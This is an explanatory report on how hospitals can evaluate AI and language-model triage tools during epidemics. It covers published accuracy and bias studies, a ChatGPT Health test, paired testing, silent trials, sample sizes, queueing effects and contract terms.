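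Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI, remote triage and related tools published between 2010 and 2025. Only four studies predicting critical illness in adults in emergency departments were similar enough to combine. Their pooled AUROC was 0.874, and a similar new study could plausibly find an AUROC between 0.803 and 0.922. In four studies that directly compared AI with another method, the AI's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

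The reviewers also projected that, per 10,000 visits, such tools would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations, in which staff treat a patient as more urgent than necessary. At that rate, a department with 200 visits a day would catch one more critically ill patient every one to four days and make roughly one or two extra false escalations a day, a trade-off most departments would accept in a normal month.

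But no hospital observed these numbers. They depend on the assumed threshold and the assumed share of critically ill patients, and both would change in an epidemic. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that the AUROCs do not show that AI is better than ordinary triage at the thresholds hospitals would use, or that it improves patients' outcomes. The studies were weakest on calibration and on testing outside the original hospitals, as the COVID-19 prediction models of 2020 had been.

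### What language models add, and how often they agree with staff

A language model can use information that is not on a purpose-built tool's list of inputs. INFORMS (2026) describes a proposed assistant that would summarise a patient's history for triage staff, particularly in large-scale crises. In its example, a man with a possible head injury needs an immediate scan because he takes warfarin, which reduces blood clotting. A busy nurse could easily miss the warfarin entry in his record.

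Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found language models more robust than conventional machine learning when triage data were missing or came from a different mix of patients. That would be an advantage in a pandemic, but the study also found biases by sex and race.

Language models differ greatly in how well they triage. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares two older models with nurses on the same children, using doctors' ratings as the standard. ChatGPT 4o chose the correct triage level for 76.1% of the children, the nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. A hospital that read only about ChatGPT 4o and then bought a product built on another model could get a tool that triages less accurately than its own nurses.

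*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests five newer models on emergency department cases. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, matched the recorded level exactly in 44.3% of cases, and all five were within one level more than 82% of the time. The models had particular trouble with the sickest patients, those at level 1. Gemini-3-Flash assigned level 1 to 1.6% of cases, against a true share of 16.8%, and rated 78% of the level 1 patients as level 2. A nurse at a hospital's front desk can see that a patient has stopped breathing and ignore the software, but nobody is there to correct it when a relative types in the symptoms at home.

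### One detail changed in the record

UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment at the Dallas center that tested whether details associated with stigma can move a patient down the queue. Philip Jarrett and colleagues took records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, and paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival. Only one patient in each pair had later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open-source language models which patient should have priority. Given neutral clinical facts, all three did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

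The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, gives the main results:

| Change to the summary | Effect on the patient who later deteriorated |
|---|---|
| Frequent visits to the emergency department | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with some harm in every model and at both hospitals |
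| History of psychiatric emergencies | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising instead of neutral phrasing | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

The "up to" figures come from the worst results, and the effects varied a lot between models. The figures measure how strongly a label shifts a model's answer, not how many patients it would harm overall. Because the researchers added the label to the patient who was going to deteriorate, any label that lowered a model's estimate of risk counted as harmful. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often on average, a model that used this fact might help some patients while harming others.

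The result on phrasing is hard to interpret because at least one of UT Southwestern's pairs differs in medical fact as well as tone: "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Still, heroin use that day is hardly a reason to make a patient wait longer, so a model that lowers the patient's priority is probably responding to something other than medical risk.

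Nurses have biases too. Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that in the Californian study of 5.3 million visits, Black patients were under-triaged about 19% more often than white patients. For patients who had recently been in intensive care, the excess was 37%. A biased tool could still improve on nurses' biased triage, but a hospital can only find out by measuring both on the same patients.

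It can also be difficult to decide whether a detail is irrelevant. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models one set of symptoms: persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea. Only the patient's stated age and gender changed. The models sent young women to the emergency room far less often than men of the same age:

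| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared at age 65. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that is more common in women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour or other mass among the possible causes. Gender is relevant to which diagnosis is likelier, but the models were wrong to discount the dangerous diagnosis because another was likelier, even though they rated the symptoms as similarly severe. All 630 trials used the same symptoms, so the experiment shows a large effect in one case but not how often it would occur across a whole department.

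A model could make a similar mistake in a pandemic. Once most patients with a fever and cough have the new disease, the model could diagnose it too quickly and miss a blood clot or bacterial sepsis.

### The Duke framework for tools that patients use

Hospitals may also want patients to use a tool before they arrive, so that people who could safely stay at home don't crowd the waiting room. In November 2026 a team led from Duke University published SAFE-Triage, a framework for testing such tools. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare two approaches. In one, GPT-5.2 did the whole job under written instructions. In the other, a statistical model set the urgency after a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, and a language model wrote the text.

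| | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model with fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Under-triage of acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Repeated runs that gave the most common level | 85% | 100% |

All but the last row come from 10,030 past emergency visits. For the last row, the team ran 40 written cases 20 times each. The statistical model always gave the same answer to the same case, but it was wrong more often, even though the team had fitted it to the same 10,030 visits, which should have made its results look better.

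A buyer cannot tell from the comparison whether the fixed questions were to blame, because the tools differed in several ways. The answers counted as correct also came from nurses who could see the patients and knew their vital signs. Neither tool had that information, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable given what the tool had to work with.

The choice of patients matters more for a pandemic, because every visit in the sample ended in a hospital admission and only 43 of the 10,030 patients were at level 4 or 5. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on who can safely stay at home, the decision a hospital would most want such a tool to help with.

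SAFE-Triage also covers how a tool communicates with patients and what it passes on to staff. Two critical care doctors gave GPT-5.2 an average score of 5.75 out of 6 and the other tool 4.63, though they knew which was which. Both tools scored lowest on asking enough questions, diagnosing correctly and recommending the right care. A committee watching a demonstration will mostly notice the writing, which can be clear and polite even when the tool gets these wrong.

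Heerschap and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade the outputs. Its scores correlated only weakly with the doctors' scores, at about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital short of clinicians therefore cannot expect another language model to grade outputs as doctors would.

The researchers also tested the tools on dangerous conditions that staff must not miss, including pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. There were only four pulmonary embolism cases, and each tool's usual answer was the correct triage level for just one of them. GPT-5.2 named the clot as the main diagnosis in 44 of 80 runs.

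### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage advice from 9 to 11 January and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026). Their log recorded the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking. The main test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each with 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, an obstacle to getting care, and an "anchoring" remark that might sway the answer. The chatbot had to choose one of four lettered options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

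It under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%), a figure that made the news. It also over-triaged the patient in 65% of responses about people who could have stayed at home.

The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack, but only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged none. The 52% under-triage rate is therefore a poor guide to its performance in emergencies in general. Its explanations for the asthma case repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The results suggest that the chatbot had trouble with a patient who was getting worse but did not yet look critically ill. A new respiratory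 disease would produce many such patients.

Race and gender had no clear effect, but the anchoring remark raised the share of answers that shifted in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%. The oddest result involved an on-screen crisis message for people with suicidal thoughts. In one case, in which the patient had identified a method, the message appeared all 16 times when the text described only symptoms, but never when the text also included laboratory results and vital signs. Nobody would have designed the tool to do this, and a test without paired versions of the case would have missed it.

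An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). DHInsights reports the company's argument that it had designed the tool for conversations in which users add information in reply to questions, while the test allowed only one message. The Mount Sinai researchers acknowledged this, but noted that their cases gave the chatbot clear, standardised information.

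In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format mattered. They used newer general models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. In their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

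The result, which had seemed to support OpenAI, reversed when the group used the original Mount Sinai cases. Across six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, the under-triage rate for the four emergency cases was 17% with the original format and 50% with free text. In every free-text error, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scorers had to classify as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also included advice to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present.

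Both rates therefore depend partly on the scoring. A hospital should test a tool in exactly the format its staff or patients will use. A good score for conversational advice doesn't show that a tool can reliably give a nurse a triage level from 1 to 5.

OpenAI has since changed the product. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant had become the free default by June, and that OpenAI rated it comparable to its most capable models on its own health evaluations. In July, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). The Mount Sinai and Australian tests cover neither GPT-5.5 Instant nor the July product. The newer versions may well be better at triage, but neither the January failure rate nor a score on OpenAI's own evaluation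 is enough evidence to decide whether they are.

### Why approval checks fit language models poorly

An approval covers a particular product for a stated use, and both are hard to define for a general language model.

A purpose-built tool with ten inputs has a limited range of situations to test, but a language model takes open-ended text. Each of the 18 kinds of detail in the UT Southwestern experiment could be present or absent, which makes 262,144 versions of a single patient, not counting differences in wording. A test file can include only a sample of them.

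A model's answer can also change when the medical facts stay the same. In the Australian test, it changed with the required format, and in the Duke test, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave different triage levels for identical text. A single sensitivity figure doesn't show this variation because it averages over many runs, while each patient's triage depends on a single run.

The model behind a product can also change. The Duke team used GPT-4o for part of its study but had to switch to GPT-5.2 for the simulations of dangerous conditions, because GPT-4o was no longer available. In ChatGPT Health, users could not choose the model. A hospital may therefore validate a product one month and use a different model the next, with the same name and screen. If the supplier rents the model from another company, even the supplier may have little control over when it changes.

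A general chatbot's developer may not list triage as an intended use. OpenAI said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). A hospital that sorts patients with such a chatbot would not even have a repurposed approval to rely on.

Suppliers can make these systems easier to check by keeping the model version, the instructions and the set of possible answers fixed, and by stating the intended use. A hospital should insist on all four, but it will still have to find out how much the finished product's answers change when the wording changes.

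### A paired test a hospital can run

In a paired test, the hospital gives the tool each case twice, changing one irrelevant detail, and counts how often the urgency rating changes. The test doesn't require diagnoses or outcomes, so a hospital can run it before it has seen enough patients with a new disease to validate the tool locally.

For example, a 58-year-old man has had a fever and cough for three days. His oxygen saturation is 92% and he is breathing 24 times a minute. The altered version adds one sentence: "He has visited this department 14 times in the past year." The hospital could test the effect of that sentence as follows:

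1. Take 200 recent cases and remove anything that identifies the patients. Two clinicians confirm that the extra sentence should not change the urgency of any of them.
2. Run each case twice without the sentence and once with it, in a new session each time. This makes 600 runs.
3. Compare the two unaltered runs to see how often the answer changes by chance.
4. Compare the first unaltered run with the altered one, counting moves up and down separately.
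5. Have a clinician read every case that became less urgent.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Less urgent | More urgent | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text run again | 8 | 8 | 184 |
| Sentence added | 27 | 7 | 166 |

The tool changes its answer in 8% of cases for no reason, which is already worth discussing with the supplier. With the sentence added, it changes 17% of its 200 answers, making 27 less urgent and 7 more urgent, a net shift of 10% towards less urgency. If the department sees 40 frequent visitors a day, about four more of them would move down the queue than up.

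To check whether the imbalance could be chance, divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

(27 − 7) ÷ √(27 + 7) = 3.4

A result above about 2 in either direction would be unlikely if the sentence had no effect. With only 50 cases and a similar pattern, such as 7 moves down and 2 up, the result would be 1.7, and the hospital could not be sure the sentence had an effect. If the hospital tested 18 details that have no effect, about one would exceed 2 by luck and raise a false alarm, so it should repeat any worrying result on fresh cases.

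When a model changes its answer after a patient's gender is swapped, the direction of the changes helps show whether the model is biased or just unstable. *EQUITRIAGE* ran this test on five models and set a threshold in advance, treating changes in up to 5% of cases as random variation. All five models exceeded it. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of cases with only a weak lean in one direction, so it was mainly unstable. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in only 12.0% of cases, but the changes put women at a disadvantage about twice as often as men. A hospital that looked only at how often answers changed would have missed this bias and worried about Nemotron-3-Super instead.

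If the supplier provides a way to submit cases automatically, a data scientist can finish the runs in an afternoon. Typing in the cases by hand, at two minutes each, would take 20 hours. A hospital that can't spare 20 hours could start with the labels that did the most harm in the UT Southwestern experiment (frequent visits and psychiatric history) and add details common among its own patients.

A tool can pass a paired test and still be inaccurate. Software that rated everyone as level 3 would pass, and the Duke team's statistical model was completely consistent while under-triaging three patients in ten. The hospital can use the test to reject a tool, but it still needs local validation before adopting one.

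A hospital that keeps the 200 unaltered cases can also use them to detect an unannounced version change. In the invented example, 16 answers differ between two runs of the same model. If the hospital repeats the cases every week and one week 40 answers differ from the original ones, the model or its instructions have probably changed. Staff can then ask the supplier what happened and repeat the paired test before continuing to rely on the tool.

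## How a hospital can vet a triage tool in two weeks

A data scientist can run a paired test in an afternoon. Measuring a tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients takes longer, and during a surge patients keep arriving while the hospital waits for the result. In 2020 and 2021, hospitals and researchers disagreed about whether they had time to wait.

### The dispute over waiting

Delay can harm patients because ordinary triage also fails. *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 11.3% of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave had caught it after admission, partly because of triage errors and slow laboratory tests. A hospital that refuses a tool still has to choose between patients. Reuter reports that Cleveland Clinic let anyone who tested positive join its home-monitoring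 programme until the numbers overwhelmed its nurses. The clinic then used a risk calculator to decide whom to contact every day.

Based on Ashour and El-Banna's projection of missed cases, a department with 200 visits a day that waits two weeks to use the tool would miss roughly 3 to 11 critically ill patients whom the tool would have caught. This assumes the tool works as well there as it does in the projection, which the hospital does not yet know.

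A long validation can outlast the need for the tool. Stanford tested its own COVID-19 risk model on 159 past patients, then checked it with Intermountain Healthcare in Salt Lake City, a process that took several months. Stanford planned to introduce the model in early 2021 but shelved it as cases fell.

Duke Health, UC San Francisco Health and LAC+USC Medical Center, a large public hospital in Los Angeles, decided against using predictive models. Erich Huang, Duke's chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model would still fit conditions a month later, as new variants spread and more people were vaccinated. Phillip Gruber, LAC+USC's chief medical information officer, thought the industry was nowhere near ready for fully automated tools. He wanted the hospital to focus on its core work and spend taxpayers' money carefully, and it did so even during an alarming winter surge. Reuter gives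 no reason for UC San Francisco Health's decision.

Huang's objection is more serious, because Michigan's sepsis alert failed in much the same way. But it is an argument against relying on an old test, so a hospital can meet it by testing the tool on current patients and setting its approval to expire after a few weeks. Gruber's objection applies most strongly to hospitals with nobody to do the testing.

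Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, told the BBC in spring 2020 that he accepted relaxed rules so that hospitals could try new tools quickly, but he wanted randomised trials to show whether the tools helped. Thomas Daniels, a respiratory specialist in Southampton who also spoke to the BBC, suggested having the software analyse some patients' X-rays and not others, then comparing how the patients fared. Nobody had yet presented such evidence, though Oakden-Rayner thought it "wouldn't be too hard to get".

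Randomisation gives a hospital a fair comparison while some patients already benefit. But it does not protect the first patients from a tool that is badly connected or set to the wrong threshold, so a short silent trial should come first.

In *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (June 2020), Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues argued that urgency called for faster oversight, not less of it. *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), a summary from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where some of them worked, lists three minimum requirements: anticipating risks quickly, checking that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight. They expected these steps to speed up useful technology by strengthening public trust. That is plausible, but the summary gives no evidence for it and doesn't say how many days each step should take.

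### A timetable with four decisions

The schedule below turns those requirements into four decisions. The hospital should write down its minimum standards before seeing any results, because a team under pressure will be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieves.

| Days | Work | Who signs | Results that mean no | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Compare the proposed use with the approved one | Head of the clinical department and Clinical Safety Officer | No legal route to the proposed use, or no test evidence for the version on offer | Device law and official guidance |
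| 2–4 | Test on stored local cases | Data scientist and head of department | Sensitivity clearly below the minimum, or a simpler method does as well | Official guidance and published studies |
| 4–14 | Silent trial | Clinical Safety Officer and imaging-system or IT manager | Results are missing, late or too inaccurate | Published studies, but no agreed standard |
| 15–42 | Limited use, switched on and off at random by day | Medical director | The tool meets the stop rule | Trials support randomising; the stop rule and expiry date are proposals |

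The two-week limit, the signatories and the numerical cut-offs are also proposals, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole. An uncertain result does not count as a pass. If the hospital has too few cases by day 14, the silent trial continues.

Much of the content has official backing. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also recommends testing on local data and naming the people responsible for monitoring.

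The Joint Commission has since begun certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey says it was the first health network to earn the certificate (*HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and does not certify individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). A certified hospital should already have an AI committee and policy, which could save it several days, but it still has to test the tool.

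The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by an American industry coalition, rates AI triage as "high impact", the second-highest of four levels. It makes the "business owner", the department that wants the tool, accountable for validating it. That department knows the work best but also has the most reason to want the tool to pass, so each of the first three decisions above needs a second signature from someone outside the department. Outside England, another senior clinician responsible for patient safety can take the Clinical Safety Officer's place.

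### Days 1 and 2: the approved use and the proposed one

The head of department writes one sentence stating which decision the tool will change, for which patients, and who will make that decision. The Clinical Safety Officer then sets the details beside the approval document, line by line. Royal Bolton's board asked whether an approval was relevant to the use at hand, and this comparison forces a specific answer. For an invented X-ray reader, it might look like this:

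| | Approved use | Proposed use | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Tuberculosis | A new viral pneumonia | Confirm that the law allows the new use |
| Patients | Adults at screening clinics | Breathless adults in the emergency department | Test on emergency patients |
| User | Radiologist | Emergency doctor at night | Train these doctors and include night cases in the test |
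| Output | Marks on the image | A score that affects admission | Compare the score with what happened to patients |
| Scan with no flag | A radiologist reads it before any decision | The patient may go home first | Restore the radiologist's review or refuse this use |
| Version | 3.1 | 3.4 | Get a list of changes and the tests of each |

Almost any tool for a new disease will have a mismatch, so finding one need not end the process. But the hospital must then get legal permission, test the tool or restrict its use. The hospital should end the process if the supplier cannot identify the version, or if nobody can say what staff will do differently when the score is high.

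The Health Sector Coordinating Council also tells hospitals to ask first whether they need AI at all. That question is worth an hour even in a crisis. In Lesotho and South Africa, for example, a rapid swab test served patients far better than X-ray software.

The hospital has to start work on two agreements on the first day because other steps depend on them. The supplier needs a lawful basis for handling any patient data, and the silent trial may also need approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that such studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster form of ethics review, but the ethics board must also decide whether the software is a medical device. Oxford ran its live test of a COVID-19 tool as an approved evaluation of its own service. A hospital could agree on a standard protocol with its ethics board before an emergency,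 then fill in only the product and the disease when one occurs.

### Days 2 to 4: stored local cases

Stored cases are the quickest source of evidence because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients. The data scientist should include every eligible patient from recent weeks, including those who went home, rather than picking clear-cut examples. It is safest to choose the threshold on the older cases and measure accuracy on the newer ones, since a threshold tends to look more accurate on the patients used to choose it.

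The hospital cannot simply adopt the supplier's threshold, because the same threshold can detect a different share of infected patients at each hospital. Soltan and colleagues at Oxford developed CURIAL-Rapide to estimate from vital signs and a blood count whether an arriving patient had COVID-19. They set the threshold in training to detect 90% of infected patients, then tested the tool at three other hospital groups. At that threshold, it detected 83.5% of infected patients in Portsmouth, with a specificity of 63.6%, but only 74.3% in Bedfordshire, with a specificity of 81.8%. The AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, hardly differed between the three groups, ranging from 0.836 to 0.854.

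The hospital should score the same patients with its current method and with a free alternative such as the National Early Warning Score. If the free score does as well as the tool, there is no reason to continue vetting the tool. At this stage, the hospital should also run the one-day checks for irrelevant features in image models and paired tests of language models.

At the start of an outbreak, a hospital may have no stored cases. It can use cases from a hospital that the epidemic reached earlier to find gross failures, but not to set the local threshold.

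### How many patients a test needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the outcome, such as infection or a move to intensive care. To measure a sensitivity of about p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

patients with the outcome = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

It then divides by the share of patients who have the outcome to get the total. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 139 patients with the outcome. A margin of 10 points needs only 35. In Michigan's first wave, 26% of the COVID-19 admissions ended in deterioration, and at that rate a hospital with 40 eligible patients a day could finish the larger test in two weeks:

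| Share of patients with the outcome | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 535 patients, 14 days | 135 patients, 4 days |
| 10% | 1,390 patients, 35 days | 350 patients, 9 days |
| 5% | 2,780 patients, 70 days | 700 patients, 18 days |

The four-day test can expose a bad tool, but it includes too few deteriorating patients to justify approving a good one for high-stakes use. If a tool catches 32 of 35 such patients, its measured sensitivity is 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97% (Wilson method). A hospital that requires at least 85% could not be confident that the tool meets its standard.

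Small tests with no misses are easy to overrate. Suppose the tool flags all 60 patients who deteriorate. A tool that misses 5% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all 60, because 0.95 to the 60th power is 0.046. Zero misses in 60 therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of patients approximates this limit. Only patients who deteriorated count toward that number. If 60 ordinary arrivals included only 16 who deteriorated, the miss rate could still be as high as about 17% even if the tool missed none of them.

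Waiting for outcomes also reduces the number of patients a hospital can count within two weeks. A silent trial from day 4 to day 14 covers 11 days and about 440 patients. If staff need three days to see whether a patient deteriorates, they can count only those who arrive by day 11. That leaves 320 patients, about 83 of them with the outcome, and a margin of error of 6.5 points. Adding the stored cases would narrow the margin if both groups were assessed with the same tool version and threshold.

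Deaths take longer still, but *AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial can measure an earlier outcome linked to the one that matters. For a tool meant to prevent deaths, that could be a need for oxygen within 48 hours. The hospital also has to find out what happened to patients it sent home. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies machine learning in healthcare at UC Berkeley, pointed out to Reuter that a hospital's records do not show when a patient goes home and dies without coming back. Staff should phone a sample of the patients sent home after three days, starting with those the tool did not flag.

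### Days 4 to 14: the silent trial

A silent trial can uncover faults that tests on stored cases miss, because the tool has to work with live data as they arrive. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but fell to 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020, when it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

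The new patients were younger, and the affected kidney was more often the right one, so the researchers first adjusted for age and side, but this barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysis, the AUROC rose to 0.85. In a second silent trial, after retraining, it was 0.91. The tool had flagged every patient, which a simple count of its results would have shown on the first day.

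The hospital should check the output daily during the trial and leave the accuracy calculation to the end. Each day, the imaging-system manager records how many patients should have had a score, how many got one, and how many minutes it took. A reasonable cut-off is that at least 98% of eligible patients get a score before staff make the decision it is meant to inform. The Clinical Safety Officer should decide in advance what happens if the hidden output reveals an immediate danger. For example, a doctor outside the treating team could review the highest scores among patients about to go home. The team should record such interventions because they slightly distort the measurement.

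Eleven days is short for a silent evaluation. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers tools that predict deterioration, found silent evaluations lasting from half a month to 10 months, averaging 4.4 months. Hospitals also have no agreed standard for running them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports wide variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. An international group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its lead, Melissa McCradden, told mivision she would like such trials to become mandatory.

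Oxford's test of CURIAL-Rapide is the closest precedent for the sequence proposed here. After testing the tool on stored records from four hospital groups, the team put two rapid blood analysers in the emergency department of the John Radcliffe Hospital. Between 18 February and 10 May 2021, the tool scored 520 patients in a silent trial. The median time from arrival to result was 45 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for a rapid antigen test and more than seven and a half hours for the laboratory test.

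Soltan and colleagues used the formula above to plan the size of the trial. They expected a sensitivity of 80%, wanted a margin of 10 points, and assumed that 15% of patients would be infected, which gave 410 patients. They decided to review the results at 500 patients in case some tests were missing. But the wave was ending, and only ten of the 436 patients with a laboratory test were positive. The reported sensitivity was 87.5%, with a confidence interval from 52.9% to 97.8%. Those figures match detecting seven of eight infected patients, so the calculation apparently left out two of the ten who tested positive.

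The trial had enough patients, but far too few of them were infected. The plan required about 62 infected patients, and the hospital was finding roughly one every eight days, so reaching that number would have taken more than 16 months. A hospital should therefore end its trial when a set number of patients have had the outcome, and check the count every day. If the count is rising too slowly, neighbouring hospitals using the same version of the tool can pool their results.

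The Oxford trial still produced useful evidence on speed and false alarms. Doctors had sent 53 patients without COVID-19 to the area for suspected cases, and the tool had cleared 31 of them.

### Patients who wait longer because of the tool

If a triage tool moves some scans forward in the queue and radiologists read no faster, other scans wait longer. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) modelled this effect at the FDA in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. In their model of brain scans, triage tools greatly reduced waits for the diseases they targeted but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent conditions.

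The simplest version of their model has one radiologist who always finishes the scan in hand and then takes the oldest flagged one. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up, and f the share of scans the tool flags. If scans arrive at random and reading times vary in the standard way the model assumes, the average waits are:

- without the tool: ρS ÷ (1 − ρ)
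- flagged scans: ρS ÷ (1 − fρ)
- unflagged scans: ρS ÷ [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

With 10 minutes a scan and a radiologist who is busy 90% of the time, the results are:

| Average wait | No tool | Tool flags 30% | Tool flags 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | – | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Unflagged scans | – | 123 minutes | 196 minutes |
| All scans | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

A patient whose pneumonia the tool misses waits 33 minutes longer than they would without the tool, as does a patient with a collapsed lung if the tool does not look for one. As the epidemic grows and the tool flags more scans, unflagged patients wait even longer, so the risk is greatest in a surge, when hospitals most want the tool. When the radiologist is busy only half the time, the effect almost disappears. The average wait is then 10 minutes without the tool, and with 30% of scans flagged it is 6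 minutes for flagged scans and 12 for the rest.

The silent trial supplies f, and the department knows its own reading times, so the data scientist can do this calculation before anyone changes the queue. As a simple safeguard, the hospital can set a maximum wait, perhaps two hours, after which an unflagged scan goes to the front. If several tools flag different diseases, the hospital must also decide whether all flags count equally. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking the diseases by urgency generally saves more time for patients with the most urgent ones, but makes patients ranked lower wait longer.

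### What the contract must allow

The hospital needs three contract terms in place before staff act on any score.

The supplier must not change the model, its instructions or its threshold during the silent trial or the limited use without the hospital's written consent. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's model terms are a good starting point. They give the hospital 30 days' notice of ordinary updates, installation in a test system first, the right to delay or reject any update, and help returning to the previous version. Urgent security patches need an exception, and the Council's terms require 72 hours' notice for them. The hospital should rerun its saved test cases after any patch.

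The hospital must be able to export every score with its time, the tool version and the patient's identifier, and a list of the patients the tool failed to score. Without this log, nobody can calculate the tool's sensitivity. The supplier should not train its models on the hospital's data without separate consent.

One of the Council's sample clauses lets either side end the contract without cause on 90 days' notice, which is too slow for a tool permitted for only four weeks. An emergency contract should end on its expiry date unless the hospital renews it, and should let the hospital switch the tool off at any time without penalty. The Council's requirement that the supplier return all data in a usable format within 30 days is reasonable.

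Another of the Council's sample clauses needs changing because it treats "performance benchmarks" as confidential, which could stop a hospital from telling others that a tool had failed. Some hospitals signed similar agreements during COVID-19. The contract should let the hospital share its own accuracy results and safety incidents with other hospitals, regulators and the public. It should also require the supplier to guarantee sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, because the Council's sample wording covers only "accuracy", a poor measure when the disease is rare.

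### Limited use from day 15

The hospital starts in one department, with trained staff, and at first lets the tool raise a patient's urgency but not lower it. Soltan and colleagues proposed a similar rule for infection control, which treats a patient as possibly infected if either their tool or the rapid antigen test is positive. On stored records, this raised sensitivity from 56.9% with the antigen test alone to 88.2%.

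They called this approach at least as safe as current practice "by design". That is true of missed infections, but false alarms can also cause harm. The tool's specificity in that test was 80%, so about one in five uninfected patients would have gone to an area with extra precautions, perhaps beside people who were infected. A hospital with few isolation rooms has to plan for those patients.

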